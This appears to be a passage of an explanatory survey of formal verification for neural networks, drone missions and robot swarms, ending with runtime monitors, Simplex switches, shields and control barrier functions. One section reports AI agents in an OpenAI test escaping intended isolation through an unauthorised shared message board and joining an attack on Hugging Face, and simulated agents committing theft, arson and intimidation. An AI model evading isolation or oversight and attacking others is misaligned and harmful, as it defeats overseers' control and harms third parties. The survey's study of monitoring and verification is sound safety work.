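and the largest value of the right-hand side is 2 − *a*. A slope of 0 gives the same limit of 2 as the intervals did. A slope of ½ gives 1.5, which is just enough to prove the claim, and a slope of 1 gives the true maximum of 1. A tool that finds a good slope can therefore prove the claim without any splitting.

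This method is called linear bound propagation because it carries the lines forward from layer to layer. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, adjusts the slopes automatically. If the limits are still too loose, it splits a unit and calculates new limits for each half, which are usually tighter because each half covers fewer possibilities.

### From days to two minutes

ACAS Xu selects one of its 45 networks based on its previous instruction and how soon the two aircraft will be at a similar height. The network receives five numbers describing the aircraft's relative position, headings and speeds. It outputs either a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no instruction.

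Katz and colleagues specified ten properties that the networks should have. One is that the network should command a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

These networks have since become a standard test for verification tools. In the 2026 competition, tools checked four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, 186 checks in total. Three tools decided all of them within the limit of 116 seconds each. Some of this improvement comes from faster hardware, since all three tools used graphics processors. The property held in 139 of the checks and failed in 47.

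A property concerns a single output from one network. A violation may not lead to a collision, because the next output, a second later, may correct the mistake. A network can also satisfy a property and still be unsafe. For example, it could always command a turn when another aircraft is ahead, as the property requires, but in the wrong direction.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran studied whole encounters instead. They used an idealised model in which the sensors are perfect, the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed, and the unmanned aircraft begins every turn immediately. The system would face harder conditions in reality, but it should at least be safe in these.

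In this method, the system rounds positions to a grid of 500 feet, speeds to steps of 100 feet per second and headings to steps of 1.5 degrees before each network runs. This limits the number of different combinations of input values the networks can receive, so the researchers can run them on every combination that matters without analysing their units. The method works for a network of any size or design, as long as it has few input variables.

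The search starts from near collisions and runs backwards:

1. Take a small set of situations in which the aircraft are too close, and assume what the last instruction was.
2. Calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on each rounded version of those earlier situations, and discard any in which they would have given a different instruction.
4. Repeat until there are no situations left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range.

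If every search runs out of situations, the rounded system is safe. If a search reaches the edge of the range, some encounter starts normally and ends in a near collision.

With four blocks of positions, 11 speed ranges for the unmanned aircraft and 12 for the other, 240 headings, five previous instructions and two kinds of vertical motion, there were 1,267,200 sets to check. The attempt to prove safety usually failed within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks and no rounding, the aircraft still came too close.

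In one encounter, a fast aircraft approached a slow one. The system commanded the slow aircraft to turn as soon as the fast one came into range, but the slow aircraft could not get clear in time. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range, which would probably require retraining the networks, or adding an instruction not to turn.

In a more worrying encounter, the unmanned aircraft was already moving away from the other aircraft's path when the system turned it back into that path. Developers often judge collision-avoidance systems by comparing the number of near collisions with and without them over many simulations. A system can do well in this comparison and still cause a few near collisions.

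In another encounter, the command changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the aircraft met. At that moment, the angle to the other aircraft had jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, as it does when that aircraft passes directly behind the unmanned one. One of the network's inputs had therefore changed by the largest possible amount, though the aircraft had barely moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the failure.

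### Failures that simulation missed

Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations under the same ideal conditions. With both aircraft at the same height, an average of 17 encounters per batch ended in a near collision, or about one in 88,000. When the aircraft were converging vertically, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million.

The simulations were also misleading about where the failures were. The backward search found a failure with the unmanned aircraft flying at 964 feet per second, but in the simulated encounters with vertical convergence, no failure had it flying faster than 343 feet per second. From the simulations alone, an engineer might reasonably have concluded that only slow aircraft were at risk.

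A proof can also establish where the trigger region ends. When Bak and Tran limited the unmanned aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used a finer grid, they proved that the rounded system was safe. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the system was unsafe.

This result is precise but not very useful in practice, because 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, and few unmanned aircraft fly that fast. The proof also covers the rounded system, not the original networks. Engineers could fix this by installing the rounding step in the real aircraft, probably with a small loss of performance. Another weakness is that the analysis checks for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second could in principle cross a danger zone 1,000 feet wide between checks.

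Another way to prove something about a whole run is to train a second network to provide the invariant. This network marks a set of states as safe, and a verification tool checks that every marked state meets the safety requirement and that the system never leaves the marked set. Ladner and colleagues include 12 such problems from control tasks with two to six variables. Three tools solved all 12, confirming six of the proposed invariants and finding counterexamples to the other six. These problems are small, but the proofs cover every state in the chosen range without the rounding that Bak and Tran needed.

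### A whole family of drone missions

The ACAS X studies modelled two aircraft in empty sky, but a delivery drone may meet a different arrangement of obstacles on every flight. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ain, Kole and colleagues treat that arrangement as an unknown for an SMT solver to find.

The model has a single drone that moves in steps through a limited three-dimensional space with obstacles, no-fly zones and altitude limits, while its battery runs down. The drone's way of flying the mission is fixed. The solver looks for an arrangement of the surroundings, and a flight through them, that breaks one of the mission's requirements. If it finds one, engineers get a concrete map and route to examine. If it proves that none exists, the mission meets its requirements in every arrangement the model allows.

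Suppose the drone flies through a grid of 2,000 cells, 20 by 20 on each of five levels. There are almost 2 million ways to place two obstacles, and one solver query covers them all. The drone has enough battery for 30 steps, its journey takes 20, and avoiding each obstacle takes at most four more. With two obstacles it needs at most 28 steps, so the solver finds no failure. With three it could need 32, and the battery might run out before the drone lands.

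Ain and colleagues describe their guarantee as "bounded", meaning that it holds only within the limits of the model. A proof for up to two obstacles gives no assurance about three, about longer missions or larger areas than the model allows, or about anything the model leaves out, such as a second drone. The solver covers far more arrangements than a set of simulations could, but engineers still have to decide whether the limits are realistic. The model is also quite abstract, so a real drone might fail to fly a route that the model treats as possible.

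### The size of network that tools can verify

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verification tools, is the best available evidence of what these tools can do. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 regular sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular sets, with 3,373 problems in total. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others.

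Its results on some of these sets were:

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Inputs that vary | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 100% |
| Generated pictures of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| Small image classifiers with a short time limit | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 180 | 84% |
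| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. The tool solved 20 of the 21 problems about generated pictures, although some of the networks involved were much larger than the CIFAR-100 classifiers. Only five inputs could vary in those problems, which probably left fewer possibilities to consider.

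The overall figure of 94% depends on which problems people submit and which of those the participants vote to include. Some sets are deliberately difficult. For CIFAR-100, the set's organisers removed images that a simple method could verify, so the tool would have solved more than 80% of an ordinary sample. It solved 63% of another set, which includes problems that α,β-CROWN had previously failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

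That set comes from a larger experiment that shows how difficult these proofs are to obtain. Its designer trained six image classifiers to be easy to verify. The best one correctly classified about 84% of ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. The tool could prove that the classifier would stay right after tiny changes to the pixels for 66% of the images, and it ran out of time on about 7%.

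The tools can also be wrong. In 2026, eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the judges counted as incorrect or as missing a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. A tool that uses a sound method can still give wrong answers if its code contains a bug, so the competition includes networks with known answers or hidden counterexamples. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no such errors and solved 92% of the problems, although its developers had written it in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. A clean record in one competition doesn't prove that the tool is free of bugs.

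Rounding errors are harder to eliminate. Most proofs treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round at every step. If an output is extremely close to the limit, the same input may violate the specification on one computer and meet it on another. The competition's judges specified one version of the software that runs the networks. An aircraft manufacturer would need to account for rounding on the aircraft's own computer.

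The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concluded that verification is "orders of magnitude behind" the best current perception models. It noted that tools were still competing on small image datasets such as CIFAR-100, and that the computation required for splitting grows exponentially with the number of successive splits. It also judged that existing methods could not feasibly scale to provide meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots).

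The National Academies' conclusion still seems right, although it relied on the 2023 competition and the tools have since become faster. The 2026 competition still used CIFAR-100, with networks of up to 3.8 million parameters. A language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is over 1,800 times as large. The competition also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 18 problems about it. Its two vision transformers, which have a similar design to language models, had fewer than 80,000 parameters each because the organisers of that set of problems had shrunk them to make verification possible.

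### Why camera images are hard to specify

Even with unlimited computing power, engineers would struggle to specify what to prove about a network that processes camera images. The ACAS Xu networks receive distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can describe "an aircraft directly ahead and approaching" with a few inequalities. But no one has a formula that separates all images of pedestrians from all other images, which is largely why engineers use neural networks for that task.

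Most proofs about image classifiers therefore concern a weaker property called local robustness. An engineer takes an image that the network classifies correctly and allows every pixel value to change by a small amount. The proof shows that the network gives the same answer for every image within those limits.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, each on a scale from 0 to 255. If each value can change by up to two steps, there are up to 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, possible images. The proof covers all of them, which testing could never do. But they all look the same to a person, and the proof doesn't cover the image you get if a pedestrian in the picture moves slightly to the left.

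*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, makes a similar criticism, contrasting these small pixel changes with practical ones such as rain, fog and objects that people have altered. It adds that formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on what an image means, because such properties usually have no mathematical definition.

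One way round this is to describe how the camera moves instead of how the pixels change. A set of problems in the 2026 competition takes this approach for indoor robots, using a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room to calculate which pixel values are possible. It covers only movements far smaller than the shaking of a moving robot's camera, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

A more ambitious method trains another network, called a generator, to draw the images from a few meaningful numbers. In the problems about a vehicle ahead, the generator receives the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that control the rest of the scene. A second network estimates the distance from the image. Verification tools treat the two as one large network with five inputs and check that the estimate stays close to the true distance. Another set of problems uses the same method for an aircraft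 steering along a taxiway by camera. The inputs there include the aircraft's sideways position and heading.

This turns a question about pixels into one that an engineer can state and a tool can often answer. The National Academies think generators could allow meaningful proofs about changes in the weather, under specific assumptions about the surroundings. But such a proof covers only the images the generator can produce. If its training pictures contained no fog, the generator probably can't draw fog, and the verified network may still misjudge the distance in fog.

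## Proofs about swarms and groups of agents

A swarm is a group of simple, usually identical robots that coordinate without a central controller. Each robot responds only to its neighbours and immediate surroundings, so its program is often small enough to model completely. But the most important requirements, such as "the swarm stays together", apply only to the whole group. So a proof has to cover all the ways the robots can interact, and the number of these grows very quickly with the size of the group.

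### NASA's asteroid swarm

In the early 2000s NASA was considering a mission called ANTS, in which about 1,000 spacecraft weighing roughly a kilogram each would explore the asteroid belt. About 80% would be workers with one instrument each. The rest would be leaders, which choose asteroids and send workers to them, and messengers, which relay communications. The spacecraft could be out of contact with Earth for long periods, so engineers would find it hard to notice or correct misbehaviour after launch.

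In *Properties of a Formal Method for Prediction of Emergent Behaviors*, Rouff, Vanderbilt and colleagues tried out four formal notations by writing a partial specification of a leader in each.

| Notation | What it could describe | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| CSP | Messages between spacecraft, including errors that depend on their order | Algorithms and calculations on data |
| WSCCS | How often a leader chooses each action | A memory for goals, and tools for more than two spacecraft |
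| Unity Logic | States and actions as logical statements | Any account of why a spacecraft chooses an action |
| X-Machines | A memory holding the leader's goals and its picture of its surroundings | A good way to predict several spacecraft together |

Only WSCCS produced numerical predictions. It gives every action a frequency and a priority. With the frequencies that Rouff and colleagues assumed, a communicating leader has a 12.5% chance of sending a message to a worker next, and a 4% chance of starting a recovery procedure. Repeating the calculation over many steps shows that a leader eventually spends a third of its time communicating, a third reasoning and a third processing data.

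These predictions are of little use for safety. Sending a message in error has a lower priority than the other actions, and in WSCCS a low-priority action never happens while a higher-priority one is available. The model therefore excludes mistakes that a safety engineer would want to study. For a group of leaders, Rouff and colleagues multiplied the frequencies of each leader's choices, which assumes that the leaders choose independently. This calculation can't reveal a problem caused by one leader's effect on another.

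Rouff and colleagues concluded that a suitable method would have to predict the behaviour of 1,000 spacecraft, but the tools for WSCCS could not handle more than two. They suggested combining the best features of the four notations.

### A rule for staying together

Later researchers made more progress by choosing a much simpler swarm. In the alpha algorithm, robots with short-range radios try to stay together using only the number of neighbours in range:

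- A robot normally moves straight ahead.
- If it has fewer than α neighbours in range, it assumes that it is leaving the swarm and turns round.
- When it has enough neighbours again, it turns in a random direction, which stops the swarm from collapsing into a heap.

Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, model-checked this rule with α = 1. Their robots move on a small square grid whose opposite edges join, so a robot that leaves on the right comes back on the left. Each robot can detect others in the eight squares around it. The requirement is

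G F *connected*₁ ∧ G F *connected*₂,

and so on for every robot. F means "eventually", so G F means that a robot may lose contact, but must always regain it later.

The result depended on how the model handled time. The requirement failed in a version where two robots took turns to move. Suppose both are heading north, one square apart, and the front robot steps out of range. The rear robot reacts first, turning round and moving south, and then the front robot turns round and follows it. They travel south for ever, always just too far apart to reconnect.

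Real robots check their connections several times during each movement, so both would notice the loss at almost the same moment. Dixon and colleagues therefore considered it more realistic to model all the robots as moving at once, although real robots have no shared clock. In that model the requirement held for two robots on every grid tested, from 5 by 5 to 8 by 8.

It failed with three robots. Two of them head north together while the third heads south from a square beside them. The third soon loses contact and turns round, but never catches up because all three move at the same speed. The first two don't turn back because each still has one neighbour. Neither doubling the radio range nor raising α to 2 helped. With α at 2, there were runs in which all three robots travelled in the same direction and none could detect both of the others.

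This was a real flaw, and the algorithm's inventor, Julien Nembrini, already knew about it. It occurs when a single link connects part of the swarm to the rest, and Nembrini had designed a second rule, the beta algorithm, to deal with it. Dixon and colleagues also reproduced the failures in a separate simulation that did not restrict robots to a small grid. The edges of the simulated space were also joined, but they checked separately that the failures did not depend on this.

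Checking stopped at three robots because of state space explosion. On the smallest grid, each robot has 25 positions, four directions and two modes of movement, which gives 200 possible states. Two robots have 40,000 joint states and three have 8 million. Four would have 1.6 billion, and 40, a typical number in simulations of the algorithm, would have about 10⁹².

The requirement would also need to change for larger swarms. If four robots split into two pairs that move apart forever, every robot still has a neighbour, so all four satisfy the formula even though the swarm has broken up.

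Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015) reduced the number of states by recording positions relative to a reference rather than absolutely. On a grid with joined edges, moving the whole swarm one square to the left changes nothing important, so a model checker need not examine both arrangements. The 25 such shifts and four rotations of a 5 by 5 grid could reduce the work by a factor of up to 100, but adding one robot multiplies the number of states by 200.

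### Counting robots instead of naming them

If the robots are identical, it often doesn't matter which one is doing what, so counter abstraction records only how many robots are in each state.

Suppose ten robots are collecting food, and each is resting, searching, carrying food or charging. If the model tracks every robot by name, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 joint states. If it records only the four totals, there are 286. In general, *n* robots with four states have

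(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)(*n* + 3)/6

possible sets of totals. For 100 robots this comes to 176,851, which a model checker can easily handle, whereas tracking each robot gives more than 10⁶⁰ states.

The method works best when each robot has few states. An alpha robot's state includes its position, so ten of them on a 5 by 5 grid have about 10²³ joint states. Counting reduces this to about 3.5 × 10¹⁶, still far too many to check one at a time. The totals also can't express a requirement about a particular robot, such as "robot 7 always gets back to its charger". The usual solution is to track one robot in full and count the others. Since the robots are identical, a proof about that one applies to all.

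A cruder version records only whether each state is empty or occupied. With four states there are 15 possibilities, excluding the one in which every state is empty. This number does not grow with the number of robots, so a single model can represent swarms of every size.

The cruder model also allows some behaviour that no real swarm could produce. If three robots are resting and all three leave, none are left resting. But the model records only whether any robot is resting, not how many, so it includes runs in which robots keep leaving for ever. A requirement that holds in this model holds in every real swarm, but one that fails may do so only because of these impossible runs.

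### Swarms of any size

Engineers often don't know how many robots will be working at once, because some break down and operators add others. They want a proof that holds for any number. Finding such proofs automatically is called parameterised verification, and Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen showed in 1986 that the problem is undecidable in general.

No tool can always decide whether a swarm is safe at every size. A line of robots, each storing one symbol and passing messages to its neighbours, can imitate a program that has one memory cell per robot. Suppose the robots all park if the program needs more cells than there are robots, and drive into each other if the program stops. A group of some size will then collide if and only if the program eventually stops, so deciding whether every size is safe would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. A model checker could in principle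 check any one size, because each group is finite, but no finite number of checks covers all sizes.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, accept that their method may sometimes run for ever without giving an answer. It works in three stages:

1. Check the requirement in the "empty or occupied" model. If it holds there, it holds for every swarm size and the work is done.
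2. Otherwise, look for a cutoff. This is a size beyond which adding robots no longer changes whether a requirement holds. The tool tries one size after another until it finds a real swarm that can reproduce the behaviour of the abstract model.
3. Check every size up to the cutoff in the ordinary way.

They tried this on the alpha algorithm, on a 5 by 5 grid with all the robots starting in the same square. The tool took about nine minutes to find the cutoff, which was three robots, and 15 seconds to check a swarm of that size. The requirement failed for three robots, so it fails for every larger swarm as well. (They give the threshold α as 2, but two robots satisfied the requirement in their test, so they were presumably counting the robot itself.) Without the cutoff, they could have checked only small swarms, one size at a time, because the tool ran out of time on seven robots.

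This failure is easy to explain in hindsight. One robot sets off west while the others set off east. The lone robot turns round and follows but never catches up, and nothing makes the others wait. Adding more robots makes no difference if they join the majority.

The method can handle only swarms of identical robots that interact solely through their surroundings or by all acting together. Kouvaros and Lomuscio had to leave out the collision-avoidance rule that real alpha robots follow, so a proof for "any number of robots" on a 5 by 5 grid allows many robots to occupy the same square.

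### The group size at which behaviour changes

Some behaviour appears only in a large enough group. Suppose robots with a radio range of 12 metres spread out evenly round a 100-metre loop of corridor. With eight robots, the gaps are 12.5 metres, so no robot can contact another. With nine, the gaps are about 11 metres, and a message can travel all the way round.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, define a property as emergent if there is some number *t* such that every swarm of *t* or more robots has it. They call *t* the emergence threshold, and in the corridor it is nine. Unlike under a definition based on what the designers had derived, a property is still emergent here even if someone calculates the threshold in advance.

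Testing a group of one size isn't enough to establish a threshold. Kouvaros and Lomuscio point out that a rule might keep ten flying robots in formation but fail when an eleventh joins.

Safety engineers often need to know when a group becomes too large. For example, the warehouse's 80-amp charging circuit can handle 16 robots however they time their returns, but not 17. The property "the circuit never overloads" therefore has no emergence threshold, but its negation has a threshold of 17. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's procedure looks for a threshold for either a property or its negation, so it can deal with properties that fail in large groups as well as those that hold. The threshold it finds may be higher than necessary. A result of 20 for the overload would be correct, but an engineer would still have to check the sizes below 20.

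Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove that this procedure always reaches a correct answer. This is consistent with Apt and Kozen's result because the procedure covers only a restricted class of swarms. The robots move in a finite area, and each one responds to which actions its neighbours take, but not to how many neighbours take them or which ones do. In effect, this prevents a larger swarm from acting as a larger memory. The surroundings can also respond only to which actions the robots take, so the model could not directly represent a circuit that adds up the current from 17 chargers. They demonstrated the procedure on the beta algorithm.

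Similar methods work for groups that have to reach agreement. In *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio built a finite model that represents groups of any size whose agents repeatedly revise their opinions. Many engineered groups need this kind of agreement, for example when robots have to choose one of two sites to explore.

### How likely a failure is

An ordinary model checker reports that a requirement fails if even one run violates it, however unlikely that run is. This can be misleading for a swarm. Suppose alpha robots start in the same square and each chooses one of four directions at random. With three robots, the chance that two go one way and the third goes the opposite way is 12 in 64, or about 19%. With ten robots, the chance that nine go one way and one goes the opposite way is about one in 26,000, but a model checker reports a failure in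 both cases. The robots can lose each other in other ways too, so the total risk is higher.

Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability of a violation instead. The engineer gives each possible change of state a probability, and the tool combines these over all the runs of the model. In an earlier study described by Dixon and colleagues, Konur, Dixon and Fisher used the probabilistic model checker PRISM to examine quantities such as the energy of a swarm of food-collecting robots. To keep the model small, they ignored the robots' positions and tracked only what the robots were doing, such as resting or searching. One version used counter abstraction.

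Such a model ignores positions, so it can't reveal failures that depend on them, such as a traffic jam at the nest entrance. If robots are less likely to find food when many of them search the same area, the modeller has to add that effect explicitly. Mean-field predictions are unreliable for the same reason when neighbours affect each other strongly.

In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano extended parameterised verification to robots that behave probabilistically. The general problem is still undecidable, so they developed a procedure that can settle only some cases and used it on several examples from swarm robotics.

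For larger or more realistic swarms, Herd, Luck and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate verification of swarm-based systems*, propose seeking approximate rather than exact answers. One simple way is to simulate the whole swarm many times from random starts and count the failures. By the 3/*n* rule, if 3,000 independent runs produce no failures, the probability of failure is probably below one in 1,000. This works for 1,000 robots as well as for three, as long as the simulation is fast enough. But it bounds only one failure rate for one swarm size, so an engineer who adds a robot has to run the simulations again.

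### When language-model agents work in groups

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next, often using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Companies increasingly run many of these agents at once. Like the robots in a swarm, the agents can affect each other in ways that nobody would discover by studying them one at a time, but each agent is far more complicated than an alpha robot.

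In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an account of a serious incident from the month before. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of agents, which it had meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents communicated through an unauthorised shared message board, and many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A proof that a single isolated agent was safe would not have covered this incident, because the agents were not isolated.

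In 2026, Emergence, a company that sells systems for running AI agents, published a simulation study of group behaviour. The published figures are the company's own. According to Verdict, a news site, the company placed ten agents in each of five simulated worlds for 15 days. One world used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, three used models from xAI, Google and OpenAI, and the fifth used a mixture. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding.

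The company recorded no violence in the Claude world. It recorded 183 crimes in the world run by xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, where all ten agents were dead within four days. Google's Gemini 3 Flash agents wrote an elaborate constitution but committed 111 arsons. The most relevant finding for verification is that agents based on Claude committed theft and intimidation in the mixed world, although those in the Claude-only world had not.

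If this finding is reliable, it is an example of what Rushby calls an unanticipated interaction. However, the evidence is weak, because Verdict describes only one world of each kind. Agents in the same world influence each other, so each world provides one result, not ten independent ones, and some of the differences could be due to chance. The company's chief executive used the results to argue for a safety layer based on formal verification, but the simulation did not test one.

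To prove something about a group like this, engineers would first need a precise statement of what the group must do. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, write the intended requirement for the whole system as *F*\* and the requirements for the separate agents as *F*₁, *F*₂ and so on. In their account, emergence occurs when every agent meets its own requirement but the system violates *F*\*. They say this happens because something is usually lost when a designer divides the overall goal into individual ones.

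In one of their examples, two agents are in neighbouring rooms, and each has to reach a target in the other room through the same narrow gap. Each agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching its target. It receives only its own position and that of its nearest target, and it learns the task alone. An engineer could prove that either agent always succeeds by itself. But neither has any information about the other, so neither can learn to give way. Altmann and colleagues suggest changing the rewards or the information the agents receive, but the designer has to discover the problem first.

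*F*\* is much harder to write for agents that do open-ended work. Winikoff (2012), in *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems*, already called for better ways to gain confidence in groups of software agents. He observed that "eventually" is often the wrong word in a requirement. Requiring that a parcel eventually arrive is too weak, because it allows delivery in ten years, and too strong, because a closed bridge may make delivery impossible.

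Engineers would also need a model of each agent. An alpha robot on the small grid has 200 states, but a language-model agent's next action can depend on everything it has read. If it has read 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are up to 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. Counter abstraction doesn't help much, because two agents running the same model are in different states as soon as they have read different things. The neural networks in language models are also far too large for the verification tools that work on aircraft controllers.

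A simpler model could describe how behaviour spreads without explaining why. Suppose one agent starts to break a rule and has a 2% chance of persuading each of the others to join in. In a group of 26, it persuades an average of 0.5 others, so the behaviour usually dies out quickly. In a group of 101, it persuades an average of two, each of whom can persuade more, and the behaviour often spreads through most of the group. The change happens at about 51 agents, much like an emergence threshold. The difficulty is that the 2% figure would have to come from experiments and would probably change with the task, the models involved and the wording of the messages.

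The most practical option at present is probably to model only what the agents can do and assume nothing about what they will decide. Suppose 50 agents can write to a shared folder, and a gateway program controls all their access to the internet. A model checker can let every agent take any permitted action at any time, and check that no customer data leaves without the gateway's approval. Because the check covers every permitted action, the proof holds for any language model. Each agent needs only a few states in the model, and counter abstraction works again because all the agents have the same permissions.

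But it holds only if the model includes every channel through which the agents can act or communicate. The agents in METR's account used one that was not supposed to exist. Even a complete list of channels doesn't prevent misbehaviour that uses only permitted actions. If all 50 agents may delete files in the shared folder, one can persuade the others to empty it without any of them needing the gateway.

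## Monitors and backup controllers during operation

A proof about what software agents can do, like the one for 50 agents behind a gateway, doesn't require predicting what they will decide. Control engineers apply the same idea to aircraft and robots, and call it runtime assurance. A complex controller acts freely while a monitor watches the system and intervenes when a proved safety condition is about to fail. Engineers don't need to know the trigger region in advance, because the monitor responds to the approaching danger rather than the input that caused it.

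*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the proof gets no harder as the complex controller grows, and that engineers needn't repeat it when that controller changes. This is a large advantage for neural networks, which are often too big to verify and which developers retrain frequently.

### The Simplex design

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. It has a complex controller for normal operation, a simpler backup controller that engineers trust, and a switch that selects between them.

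The switch can't simply wait for a violation. A car 10 metres from a wall at 20 metres per second hasn't hit anything yet, but no ordinary brakes could stop it in time. Engineers therefore define a safe set, which contains only states from which the backup can avoid a violation for ever. At each step, the switch works like this:

1. It predicts the system's next state if the complex controller's command goes ahead.
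2. If that state is in the safe set, it lets the command through.
3. Otherwise, it uses the backup's command.

If the system starts in the safe set, it stays there, because a command from the complex controller is carried out only if it leads to another safe state, and the backup's commands always lead to one. Being in the safe set is therefore an invariant, like the warehouse robot having enough room to stop.

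Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance, but this is often impractical for complicated systems. They can instead simulate the backup controller at every step and check that it would still succeed. The simulation has to end in a state known to be safe, such as a parked car, an aircraft circling in clear airspace or a spacecraft in an orbit that avoids nearby spacecraft. The further ahead the simulation runs, the more an error in the model matters.

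The backup doesn't always have to be simple. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems in which an unverified program proposes escape routes and a monitor checks each one. If the program fails to find a new route, the system follows the last one that passed the check.

Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the main controller. If the switch returns it as soon as the danger is over, the main controller may recreate the danger at once, and control can pass back and forth many times a second. This chatter can wear out machinery and alarm passengers. A latched system avoids it by keeping the backup in control until a further condition is met, such as the vehicle having stopped.

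### A 50-metre braking rule

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. Its backup controller applies the brakes fully, which slows the car at 5 metres per second squared after a half-second delay. The car covers 10 metres during the delay and another 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking, so the backup must act at least 50 metres from the obstacle.

If the monitor reads the distance ten times a second, the car moves 2 metres between readings. The switch lets the complex controller continue only if the car will still be at least 50 metres away at the next reading. The backup therefore takes over between 50 and 52 metres from the obstacle.

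This calculation assumes that the car doesn't speed up during the delay. If the complex controller can accelerate the car at 2 metres per second squared until the brakes take effect, the car reaches 21 metres per second and needs about 54 metres. A guarantee that holds for any complex controller has to allow for the worst thing that controller could do before the backup takes effect.

### Shields for learned policies

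A program that learns by trial and error will try dangerous actions unless something stops it. Its designers can subtract points for each crash, but this only discourages crashes, and it is hard to choose a penalty that discourages them without making the program too cautious. A shield blocks the dangerous actions instead.

For a small model, engineers can construct a shield by working backwards. They mark every state in which the robot has crashed, then every state from which all available actions lead to a marked state, and repeat this second step until there are no new states to mark. The shield allows only actions that lead to unmarked states. The warehouse robot needs 2 metres to stop, so engineers mark the state in which it is cruising 1.5 metres from the wall. "Carry on" at 2.5 metres leads to that state, so the shield forbids it. The finished shield allows "carry on" only when the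 reading is above 3 metres, which is the rule the earlier proof produced.

A shield can protect a robot during and after training. Hobbs and colleagues say researchers are still working out how best to include one in training. A robot trained with a shield may learn to drive at walls because the shield always stops it, and then crash if someone removes the shield.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch does nothing until the last moment and then hands over completely. A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. Engineers describe the safe set with a function *h* of the state *x*, where *h*(*x*) ≥ 0 means safe. If the state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u* when the command is *u*, then *h* is a control barrier function if every safe state has some permitted command that satisfies

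∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)).

The left-hand side is the rate at which *h* changes. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The inequality lets *h* fall quickly when the system is far from danger, but less quickly as *h* approaches zero. At zero, *h* can't fall at all, so the system never leaves the safe set.

For the car, ignoring the delay, let *h* = *d* − *v*²/10, which is the distance left over if the car brakes fully now. Let *a* be the acceleration and α(*h*) = *h*/2. The inequality then becomes

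*a* ≤ 5*h*/(2*v*) − 5.

When the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and is 80 metres from the obstacle, *h* is 40 and the car may not accelerate. If it is still at that speed at 60 metres, it must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or more. If it is still at that speed at 40 metres, it must brake fully. Full braking always satisfies the inequality, so there is always a permitted command. At each moment, a program called a safety filter picks the permitted command closest to the complex controller's output.

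Choosing α(*h*) = 2*h* would make the intervention later and harsher, because the car could keep its speed until it was 50 metres away. Hobbs and colleagues found that barrier filters were slightly more cautious than Simplex in a simulation of a car approaching a wall.

Hobbs and colleagues present these filters as a cure for chatter, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter as one of their problems. The disagreement may be partly about implementation, since a real computer updates its commands at intervals, whereas in theory they change continuously. The 2026 paper also criticises the amount of computation needed to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and describes Simplex as better suited to systems with little computing power and tight deadlines.

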